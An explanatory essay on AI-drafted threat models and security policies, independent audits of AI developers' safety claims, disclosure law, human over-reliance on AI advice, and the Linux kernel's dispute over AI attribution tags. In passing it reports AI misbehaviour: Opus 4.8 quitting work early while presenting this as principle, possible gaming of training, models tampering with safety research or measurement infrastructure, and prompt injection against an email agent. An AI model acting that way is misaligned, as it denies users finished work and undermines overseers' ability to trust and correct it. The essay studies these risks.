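Defenders of AI drafting can fairly reply that human vendors have the same conflict of interest. Companies have always written the security documentation for their own products because they know them best, and customers have learned to read it with some suspicion. Having an Anthropic employee write the document instead of Claude would not remove the conflict, and using a rival's model might bias the document in the opposite direction.

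A model may also have learned the typical failures of language models well, because people have written so much about them. ThreMoLIA's success with the banking application's AI feature is evidence that language models don't generally miss such risks.

People can also check a draft. If the assistant writes that the email agent's command runner accepts only five commands, a reviewer can try a sixth. Checking works much less well for omissions and judgements of severity, because the reviewer has nothing definite to test.

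A biased employee affects one company's documents, but a popular coding assistant drafts for thousands of projects, so a slight bias would push all of them the same way. Readers who compared several projects might then take the agreement as evidence that the shared view was correct.

On balance, the argument supports two limits on the model, but not a ban on such drafts. The model would not decide alone what a threat model of its own developer's product excludes, and it would not be the only reviewer of that decision.

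### What Anthropic's models do in its own safety documents

Anthropic has faced the same problem on a larger scale, because its models now help produce the evidence about themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 debugged some of the software that Anthropic used to test it, because staff were short of time. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reproduces a comment that quotes Anthropic's warning that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

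Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview is mainly about a related danger, that an AI could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. This is close to Magpie's "steered agent", except that no outsider needs to steer the AI.

Claude models did much of the reading in the assessment of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand records from Opus 4.8's training and rated how worrying each summary was. Several researchers then looked at these summaries and related records. In a separate audit, two other Claude models questioned Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 sessions, and a judge model scored its behaviour. One score measured "self-serving bias", meaning subtle favouritism by Opus 4.8 towards itself or its developer.

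According to Anthropic, the two questioning models generally agreed, and swapping one for the other never reversed a significant comparison between models. This is useful evidence against a quirk in one of them, but it can't rule out a shared blind spot, since both come from the same company.

Anthropic also asked a model, Mythos Preview, to review a near-final draft of the system card's section on alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It gave Mythos Preview access to many of its internal chat channels, including most of the staff's discussion of the alignment assessment. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns, and requested a short opinion fit for publication.

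Mythos Preview called the draft "a broadly accurate and candid summary" and reported no false statements, but it found gaps. The draft stated that speculation about graders hadn't affected the model's outward behaviour, but Mythos Preview noted that no test had looked specifically for a model gaming its training. It also recommended a clearer account of a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. Anthropic published the review, called it broadly reasonable, and agreed that ideally it would have better measurements of models gaming their training.

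Few outside reviewers could have read that many internal discussions, and the criticisms are specific enough to be useful. An obvious weakness is that the company wrote the question, trained the reviewer and chose to publish the answer. The question was also narrow, because Mythos Preview compared the draft with what the staff believed. If the staff were wrong, an accurate summary of their views would still have passed. In its review of the February risk report, METR asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion and found that it didn't.

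When it wasn't warned, the reviewer found its earlier opinion on the Opus 4.7 system card and produced a very similar one. Anthropic had to tell it to avoid such discussions and start afresh.

### Independent evaluators

An outside evaluator should have less to gain from a favourable answer. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would receive access similar to an employee's. One criterion was that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto their conclusions. But Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

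That was an improvement on earlier terms. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, though it removed nothing.

The redactions mattered in November, when METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the estimate for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and accepted free use of the models but no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

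METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

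When a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report either. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would interest its competitors. But a company with something embarrassing to hide would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which is the case, so they have to trust METR.

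METR has given readers some reason to trust its reviews. It criticised the February report and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be polite, so public disagreement is better evidence of its independence than praise would be.

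OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the outside groups. A comparison of three arrangements shows that the published terms differ between evaluators.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can use | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluators may reveal about the limits |
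|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access like an employee's | Non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |
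| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees | How redactions or missing confirmations weaken the conclusions |

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work, and it approves the staff. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see the findings that aren't made public.

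Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the publication rules, under which OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter a good deal, because staff often mention things in conversation that nobody has written down.

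The independence of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is doubtful. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence that the firm values its independence.

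Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, and Transluce describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's. Apollo was free to speak about the pilot, and by 4 December it had said that OpenAI had narrowed it, perhaps so much that Apollo couldn't determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

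Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, so auditors don't yet have much to verify. A good threat model of ordinary software does contain such claims. For example, anyone with a copy of the email agent can test the claim "The command runner accepts only five commands" without needing permission.

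These programmes don't cover the threat models of products that other people build on the companies' models, but they still matter for those documents. If the email agent's team quotes a published figure for how often its model resists planted instructions, it is relying on a measurement by the model's developer, which has a conflict of interest. The team should name the source of the figure and preferably run some attacks of its own.

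### Who is legally answerable

Three laws are relevant to false statements in published safety documents. All three place the duty on companies or other organisations, regardless of who or what wrote the text.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

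There is an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that published an AI-written claim without checking it would probably struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years.

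New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, prohibits large developers from making false or misleading statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Neither law would do much about a bad SECURITY.md, because both concern the developers of frontier models and very serious harm. In California's law, SB 53, that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 would hold Anthropic responsible for its own framework even if Claude drafted it, but it doesn't make Anthropic or the maintainers liable if Claude drafts a wrong exclusion for the email agent.

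The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to ordinary threat models, because it covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, document the assessment, have a policy for handling vulnerability reports, and sign a declaration that the product meets the law's requirements. By signing, the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties, and €5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request.

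The Act doesn't cover volunteers who publish free software without any commercial activity. A foundation that supports open-source software used in business, as Apache does, would probably count as a "steward". Stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines.

A company that builds the email agent into a product it sells is the manufacturer. It must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable use and take due care over the open-source parts it includes. The company can see from the volunteers' line excluding prompt injection that they won't fix the problem, but the company still has to deal with it.

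## How should people review a draft, and does review catch the errors?

Maintainers have to decide whether to trust a draft threat model before they publish it. Review can catch errors, as it did when okumin corrected the guess about Hive's network. But in the experiments closest to this task, people accepted many of an AI's wrong suggestions. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors maintainers catch in a real AI-written threat model.

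### GitLab's two reviews

GitLab, which hosts software projects, has made an AI agent the main way for its staff to write threat models. According to GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, the Threat Model Agent asks an employee about a new feature, then drafts a diagram of how data moves through it, a table of threats and a classification of the data. The employee confirms each threat before the agent includes it. The agent can also score the document against a 22-point checklist and list the most important gaps.

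When the employee agrees, the agent opens a draft merge request, which is GitLab's name for a pull request. The team that built the feature checks the draft against how the feature works, removes false alarms and adds missing threats. GitLab's application-security team then reviews the finished version. GitLab tells authors that this second review does not replace their own. This division makes sense because the developers know the feature and the security team knows more about attacks.

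The checklist helps GitLab keep its documents complete and uniform, but a complete document can still be false. The agent that wrote the draft also scores it, often in the same conversation, and Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own work too favorably in that setting. An employee can avoid this by opening a new chat and giving the agent a link to the draft, which GitLab supports for resuming interrupted work.

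GitLab gives no figures for how many errors either review finds. It advises staff to use at least Claude Opus 5, because smaller models miss noticeably more threats. It also wants each threat to have its own issue, with a person assigned and a due date, so that work on the threats continues after the document is approved.

### Reading a document or answering questions

GitLab's reviewers mostly correct a finished document, while Apache's maintainers also answer numbered questions about the assistant's guesses. No study seems to have compared the two methods. The table is a judgement based largely on what happened in Apache's reviews.

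| Error in the draft | Reading the finished document | Answering the drafter's questions |
|---|---|---|
| A component that doesn't exist | Likely to catch it, if the reader knows the software | Catches it only if there is a question about it |
| A wrong guess about what the team intended | Easy to miss among true sentences | Likely to catch it |
| A guess stated as a fact | May catch it, if the reader is suspicious | Misses it, because there is no question |
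| Two files that contradict each other | Catches it if someone reads both | Misses it |
| A missing threat | Often misses it | Usually misses it |

The Hive review shows why a project needs both. Answering the question about the network corrected a guess in the threat model but left the same guess in AGENTS.md.

The wording of a question matters too. A tired volunteer may just say yes to "Is it correct that users run the agent in an isolated environment?", but "Where do users run the agent?" requires them to think of an answer before seeing the draft's. Liu and Gao, summarizing earlier research, report that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it.

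This makes the near-total agreement in the APISIX review harder to interpret. The guesses may have been good, or the chair may have been inclined to agree.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured this inclination on general questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They selected questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. These included logic puzzles, reading comprehension, expert-level science, and questions about conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. Before answering, members of the public saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

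Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The wrong suggestions didn't appear to make people less accurate. On the questions the model got wrong, people were right 19% of the time without help and 25% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. More worryingly, people with the suggestions answered 38.3% of all the questions correctly, barely more than the 37.7% the model answered correctly alone.

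If maintainers reviewed threat models this way, the approved document would be about as accurate as the draft. Maintainers should do better because they know their own software, while most participants had no special knowledge of the questions. But Xu and colleagues found that wrong suggestions were especially harmful on tedious tasks, where people used them as a shortcut. Checking 40 claims about settings and network ports is tedious even for an expert. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by directing people to the relevant part of a long text. A draft that gives a file and line number for each claim should help in the same way.

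The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people to answer the ones the model was unsure about. People given these smaller questions were no more accurate when the model was right than when they worked without help, so the method avoided over-reliance partly because people didn't benefit from the model's correct answers. The paper is inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's own answers to the smaller questions.

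Its failures are more relevant to Apache's method. Every deception case in the test ended with a wrong answer. In one, an AI tutor was trying to get someone to click a malicious link, and the model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Maintainers who only answer a drafter's questions could miss a threat in the same way, so the list should end with an open question such as "What could a hostile sender do that this draft doesn't mention?"

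*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to security review. In a pilot, 41 master's students judged 20 threats to two systems, one for updating code on GitHub and one for deploying software in the cloud. Half the threats were real and half bogus. Some students could ask GPT-3.5 for advice, and some received a diagram of how data moved through the system. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

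| Help available | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct verdicts, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| AI only | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |

The students with AI advice accepted more threats, both real and bogus. Those with both kinds of help did barely better than guessing. All 21 students who could consult the AI took its first advice. Most of them had little or no background in security.

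This is weak evidence about current practice, because the groups had about ten students each and the model is very old. Mbaka and Tuma planned a full experiment with professionals, but its results don't seem to have been published. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with 98 students, which tested diagrams without AI advice. Students who had a data flow diagram as well as another kind of diagram found the data flow diagram useful, but it made no significant difference to how well they judged the threats. A maintainer's feeling that an AI reviewer helped may be no better a guide to whether it did.

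The design is still worth copying: a project could add five false claims to a practice version of its threat model and count how many its reviewers find. That would show whether a high rate of agreement, like the one at APISIX, comes from good guesses in the draft or from reviewers approving too easily.

More recent evidence comes from penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 testers eight hours each on identical networks. Half could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the two groups were matched by experience. The testers with AI made more valid findings and reached more machines. People contributed to these results, since the same AI working alone never gained a foothold on an internal machine. But the testers with AI also strayed outside the authorised scope much more often,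 and their AI-written reports could be inaccurate or incomplete. Human involvement was not enough to keep the work within written limits, and the reviewer of a threat model often has to decide what the limits should be.

Developers also write insecure code without AI. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) tested 44 professional developers with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure program in either condition. Many didn't realise that their code was insecure, although they knew the researchers would assess its security.

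### How maintainers treat agents' security changes

GitHub records show what maintainers do outside experiments. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and confirmed that 1,293 concerned security. They also examined pull requests by people in some of the same repositories.

| Pull requests | Accepted | Median time until closed |
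|---|---|---|
| Security changes by agents | 61.5% | 3.9 hours |
| Other changes by agents | 77.3% | 0.1 hours |
| Security changes by people | 79.2% | 7.0 hours |
| Other changes by people | 83.5% | 4.4 hours |

Maintainers reviewed agents' security changes more cautiously than agents' other work. They accepted a smaller share, took longer and wrote more than twice as many comments. But much of the gap in acceptance came from the size of the changes, which the researchers measured by the length of each pull request's description. For short and medium descriptions, maintainers accepted about 86% of agents' security changes and 84% of their other changes. The rates differed clearly only for the longest descriptions, where maintainers accepted 53% of security changes and 60% of others.

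A new SECURITY.md fits best in the study's configuration and compliance category, which includes policy definitions. Half of the changes in this category were closed within 52 minutes, the shortest median of the four security categories, but some took so much longer that the average was over five days. Maintainers accepted 70% of the changes they decided on. Someone could read a one-page policy in 52 minutes, but the figure doesn't show that anyone did. Some quick approvals probably came from developers who had asked for the change themselves.

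Siddiq and colleagues measured acceptance but didn't check whether the accepted changes were correct or the rejected ones wrong. Their data end in September 2025, before many of the current agents existed. The study suggests that maintainers don't accept every AI-written security change, but they may review a short policy file less carefully than its consequences warrant.

### What a team loses by not doing the work

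Even perfect review might not replace what a team learns by making its own threat model. Adam Shostack argues in *How could LLMs change threat modeling* (Shostack + Friends Blog) that much of the work goes into creating records, while "a lot of the value is participants engaging in the work". A team that finds a better place for a trust boundary may change its design immediately and record almost none of its reasoning.

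The email agent's team might sketch its system on a whiteboard, notice that the model can send commands straight to the operating system, and add an approval step before writing any code. An assistant that drafts a threat model from the finished repository can report that the step is missing, but adding it then takes more work. The team may also understand its rules less well if an assistant drafts them. A maintainer who argued about an exclusion is more likely to recognise a report that the exclusion was never meant to cover, even a year later.

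*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found that developers who use coding assistants now seem to think about security while reviewing code, whereas they used to think about it while writing. If an assistant also writes the threat model, developers receive both the code and the list of its security risks already written.

Izar Tarandach advocates threat modelling as a continuous part of development and is open to using AI in it. In remarks that Shostack quotes, he recommends treating the model like a friend who asks awkward questions at the worst time, but warns against letting it file threats by itself, which he calls "vibe threat modeling". In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, Shostack adds that AI output tends to be both confident and tedious, so it persuades readers while boring them.

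The usual reply is that a draft can start the discussion. GitLab gives this reason for its agent, which spares employees from starting with a blank page. JMeter is the best example, because without a draft to correct, its maintainers might not have looked at how the program loads test plans. Shostack also accepts that AI threat modelling could improve security when the alternative is no threat modelling, or threat modelling by untrained people.

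This reply is convincing when people do have the discussion. A draft can also narrow that discussion, since a team that starts with 12 listed threats may spend the meeting on those 12. The email agent's maintainers can get most of the benefit of both methods by spending 20 minutes drawing the system and listing their own worries before anyone opens the draft. This is much less work than writing the whole document, and it gives them something to compare the draft with.

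### Reviewing a one-page draft

Suppose Claude Code has written a short threat model for the email agent. These are its main claims, with the provenance tags that Apache uses.

| Line | Claim | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who can only send email must not be able to cause a command to run | Documented |
| 2 | Users run the agent in an isolated environment with no private files | Inferred |
| 3 | The command runner accepts only five listed commands | Documented |
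| 4 | The user approves every command before it runs | Documented |
| 5 | Attachments that the user saves are trusted input | Inferred |
| 6 | We do not accept reports that the model followed an instruction in an email | Inferred |
| 7 | We respond to all reports within 48 hours | None |

The maintainers have made their own sketch and list, so they start with scope and exclusions. Lines 2, 5 and 6 could each be used to close a report, so they try to name an example for each. Line 6 would close the report about the stolen tax returns, even though that attack breaks the promise in line 1. They narrow line 6 to cases where no command ran without approval and no private data left the computer. Research on over-reliance supports making their own list first. Starting with the exclusions is a judgement based on the damage a wrong exclusion can do.

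The maintainers check the inferred claims next. One maintainer asks the others where people install the agent, without reading line 2 aloud. They answer that most people use their own laptops, as the project's installation guide recommends. Line 2 is therefore false, and they delete it. Line 7 has no tag because nobody ever made the promise it states. The three volunteers replace it with "We aim to reply within two weeks." The Hive review shows that this step can correct a serious mistake, but there is no good estimate of how often it does.

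They then check the factual claims against the code. A maintainer sends the command runner a sixth command, which it refuses, so line 3 can stay. For line 4, the maintainer opens a new conversation and asks the assistant to find the code that requests approval. The assistant finds approval requests before the agent deletes or uploads a file, but none before it saves an attachment. The "documented" tag was accurate because the claim came from the project's README, but the README was wrong. The team adds the missing approval and holds back line 4 until users have the new version. This step has fairly good support. Liu and Gao found that one model caught more flaws after checking each assurance separately, and a person can confirm the result by running the program.

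To test the draft on past bugs, a maintainer who hasn't worked on it uses it to judge eight reports. Five describe real problems from the project's history and from advisories about similar software. The other three are false alarms, included because a policy that accepts everything would pass a test made up only of real bugs. In one old bug, an attachment's file name contained a command, which ran when the user saved the file. Line 5 of the draft would have led the maintainer to close that report, so the team rewrites the line to say that file names are untrusted. Magpie's maintainers found three bad exclusions with a similar test, which is strong evidence that it can work, though from only one project.

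The maintainers bring in a second AI reader after these corrections, so that its review doesn't focus on mistakes they could find themselves. Because Claude wrote the draft, they choose a model from another company. They ask it to list threats from the repository before showing it the draft. Its review turns up an input the draft doesn't mention, which is that the agent also reads calendar invitations. The maintainers check its two other suggestions and reject them.

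The experiments on self-attribution bias support reviewing a draft in a new conversation. The case for using a different model family is weaker. *Structured but Fragile* recommends combining several models because their joint answers are more stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

One maintainer, other than the person who prompted the assistant, should then approve the document by name. The person who prompted it has already spent time on the draft and may want to be finished. The approver puts their name and the date beside each exclusion, so that a researcher who disagrees knows whom to ask. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues argue that threat models should record who is responsible for validating AI output. No experiment seems to show that naming an approver improves a review, so this recommendation is based on judgement.

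The maintainers also use judgement to set the date for revision. They choose six months, or sooner if the agent gets a new command, a new source of input or a different model. GitLab similarly expects a revision when a feature changes or people start using it in a new setting. When the date comes, the maintainers reread SECURITY.md, AGENTS.md and the threat model together to check that the documents still agree. They also recheck a few of the reports they closed under each exclusion.

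## Should the document say that an AI wrote it?

After their review, the email agent's maintainers know who approved each exclusion, which claims they checked, and that Claude Code wrote the draft. A researcher who opens the published threat model knows only what the maintainers wrote down. Most open-source projects with rules on disclosing AI help ask contributors to disclose it in the discussion of a change or in the project's version history, rather than in the document itself. In 2026, Linux kernel developers argued at length over what this record of AI help should contain and whether to keep it.

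### What the trailers assert

Developers save changes with Git, a program that stores each set of changes as a commit with a short message. A commit trailer is a line at the end of that message. Four trailers are relevant to whether a document should say that an AI wrote it.

| Trailer | Example | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | Signed-off-by: Ana Novak | This person certifies the right to submit the change under the project's licence |
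| Co-Authored-By | Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.8 | The named person or tool wrote part of the change |
| Generated-by | Generated-by: Claude Code | The tool produced some of the content |
| Assisted-by | Assisted-by: LLM | A tool helped, to an unstated extent |

Only "Signed-off-by" is a legal statement. It refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors certify that they wrote a change or otherwise have the right to submit it. Signing off doesn't certify that the change is correct, so someone could sign off on a threat model without checking any of its exclusions.

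Projects do not all share a definition of the other three. Some coding assistants add a "Co-Authored-By" line by default, so the line may reflect a setting that nobody thought about.

### Who may sign for a kernel patch

The Linux kernel's developers added a guidance file, *AI Coding Assistants*, after reaching a consensus at their 2025 summit, according to the file's history log. *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing rules, sign off, and take full responsibility.

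The same guidance requires an assistant that finds a bug to read the kernel's threat model and determine whether the bug is a vulnerability. The assistant must leave the result for a person to review and may not send anything itself. It must also say if it couldn't build or test its fix.

The developers argued mainly about "Assisted-by". In the earlier version of the guidance, they asked contributors to name the tool and the model version, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Coccinelle and Sparse are conventional programs for analysing code.

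### The dispute over naming the model

On 1 July, the kernel developer Brauner (2026) objected in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* that the kernel's history had become "a bit like a free advertising platform" for AI companies. Brauner couldn't see what anyone did with the information, and thought most people outside the core group didn't disclose their use of AI anyway. Brauner preferred to have no disclosure rule, but offered "Assisted-by: LLM" as a compromise.

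Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied the same day that, as far as Corbet remembered, the original discussions gave two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruling on copyright went against one model, or a model turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw, the developers could find the commits that might be affected. Corbet wouldn't guess whether naming the model would ever prove useful for either purpose.

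Both reasons depend on people using the tag. Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. After a ruling against some model, a search would find only the commits of people who had followed the rule. A partial list is still better than none, but nobody could be sure that the remaining code contained none of the model's output.

The next day, Jeff Layton proposed deleting the attribution section, in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. Kroah-Hartman (2026) objected and wanted a tag, however it was worded, to signal that a patch needed a different kind of review from a patch made only by a person.

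Others doubted that the signal was clear enough. Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that when the tag was missing, nobody could tell whether or how a contributor had used a language model, and that when it was present, the "how" was still a mystery. In another reply, a developer asked how much help required a tag, listing cases from a patch generated in one attempt to a fix written by hand after an AI helped reproduce the bug. Someone else had suggested adding a comment to the tag, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

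By 22 July several reviewers supported the compromise. Corbet (2026) posted it again in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, mentioning that at least one maintainer was removing "Assisted-by" tags from patches before accepting them, and asked whether the shorter tag would be enough to stop this. Konstantin Ryabitsev described a version that also listed the tasks, such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", but didn't ask for it to become the rule.

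The developers adopted "Assisted-by: LLM", which settled the argument about model names but not whether to have a tag at all. In October, Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the test versions of Linux 7.3 had the tag, but developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the requirement.

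On 15 October, Posch reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) that the decision seemed certain to go ahead. Linuxiac noted a day later that the developers had not yet merged the change. According to the news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still wanted to know how contributors had made a patch. They had agreed that this information could go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, so it would no longer be part of the commit.

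LPAR, a critical blog, objects that nobody will be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. The loss is real but smaller than it sounds, because 90% of commits had no tag and the tag never showed which lines the AI had written.

The kernel developers' solution works better for code than for threat models. A reviewer needs to know about AI help before accepting a patch, but afterwards anyone can test the code. Most readers see a threat model after the maintainers have accepted it, and they can't run a test to check whether excluding a threat was right.

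### Kubernetes and Apache

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has a policy that requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list an AI as co-author or add an "assisted-by" trailer. Pinchart (2026) brought the policy to the kernel developers' attention by quoting LWN, and wanted something similar for the kernel. Reviewers would learn about the AI in time to read more carefully, and the permanent history would credit only people.

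Apache projects differ on whether commit messages should credit AI. The commits for the security team's threat models do, such as JMeter's, which lists Claude as a co-author. Kafka, a data-streaming system, has maintainers who ask contributors who used AI to add "Co-Authored-By", "Generated-by" or a similar line. Apache Magpie's rule for its own repository is "no AI Co-Authored-By".

A project can ban AI co-author tags to keep people accountable for their code, rather than to hide AI use. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove the tags and take full ownership of every line. When only a person's name is on the commit, that person can't easily blame a tool, but the reader loses a clue about what kinds of mistakes to look for.

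### What AI policies ask for

Two surveys measured how common such rules are. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) extended the work to 2,000 repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations.

| | Hora and Robbes | Hora and colleagues |
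|---|---|---|
| AI policies found | 118 | 281 |
| Allow or encourage AI help | 78% | 83% |
| Discourage or forbid it | 22% | 15% |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 49% |
| Require a person's involvement | 74% | 67% |

The small differences between the columns don't show a trend, because the samples and some of the definitions changed. For example, the later figure for involvement counts only policies that require a high level of involvement, such as understanding and testing the change. The disclosure figures may also be slightly too high. Hora and Robbes list Electron among the projects that require disclosure, but Electron's policy only encourages it.

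These percentages cover only projects that have a policy, and most don't. In the larger survey, the researchers found a policy in 245 of the 2,000 repositories (about 12%), though their keyword search could have missed some. They counted documentation together with code, so a contributor who submits a SECURITY.md file would normally follow the same rule as someone submitting a bug fix.

Hora and colleagues also recorded where contributors have to disclose AI help. Of the 105 places named in the policies, 68 were the description of a pull request and 28 were the commit message. Only one, a comment in the code, was inside the files that users receive. The policies most often ask contributors to describe how they used AI, and next most often to name the tool. None of the researchers' categories covers which parts a person checked. Two-thirds of the policies require a person to be closely involved,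 but the disclosure rules seldom leave later readers any record of what that person did.

### Labels a reader can see

Someone deciding whether to install the email agent will probably read its threat model on a website or in the downloaded files, where they won't see the commit message unless they look for it. If a company copies one of the exclusions into its own documents, the commit message's trailer isn't copied with it.

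Even a reader who finds the co-author trailer learns little about any particular sentence. JMeter's trailer applies equally to the claims that maintainers had confirmed and to those that were still the assistant's guesses.

Maintainers can put better information in the document itself.

| Label | What a reader learns | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | An AI contributed to a change | Which claims it wrote, and whether anyone checked them |
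| Notice at the top | An AI drafted the document | Whether anyone has checked it since |
| Status line | Who reviewed which version, and when | How carefully they read each claim |
| Provenance tags | Where each claim came from | Which threats are missing |

Magpie's maintainers use the last two. Their header gives the exact version of the code that the threat model covers, the status "Maintainer-reviewed, 2026-11", and the number of claims with each tag. According to the header, somebody checked the answers to the draft's open questions against the code, and no inferred claims or unapproved assumptions remain. The header would be better with the reviewer's name.

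The header doesn't mention whether an AI helped write the text, and that may not matter much if someone who knows the software has checked the claims. The maintainers of ClickHouse, a database, take roughly this view of AI in general. Hora and Robbes quote their policy, which treats AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard, and doesn't require disclosure.

People miss errors when they review AI drafts, and some of those errors are recognisable. A researcher who knows that an assistant drafted the document has reason to question a line that would fit any project, such as a promise to answer within 48 hours. A notice that an AI drafted the document takes only one sentence, so there is little reason to leave it out.

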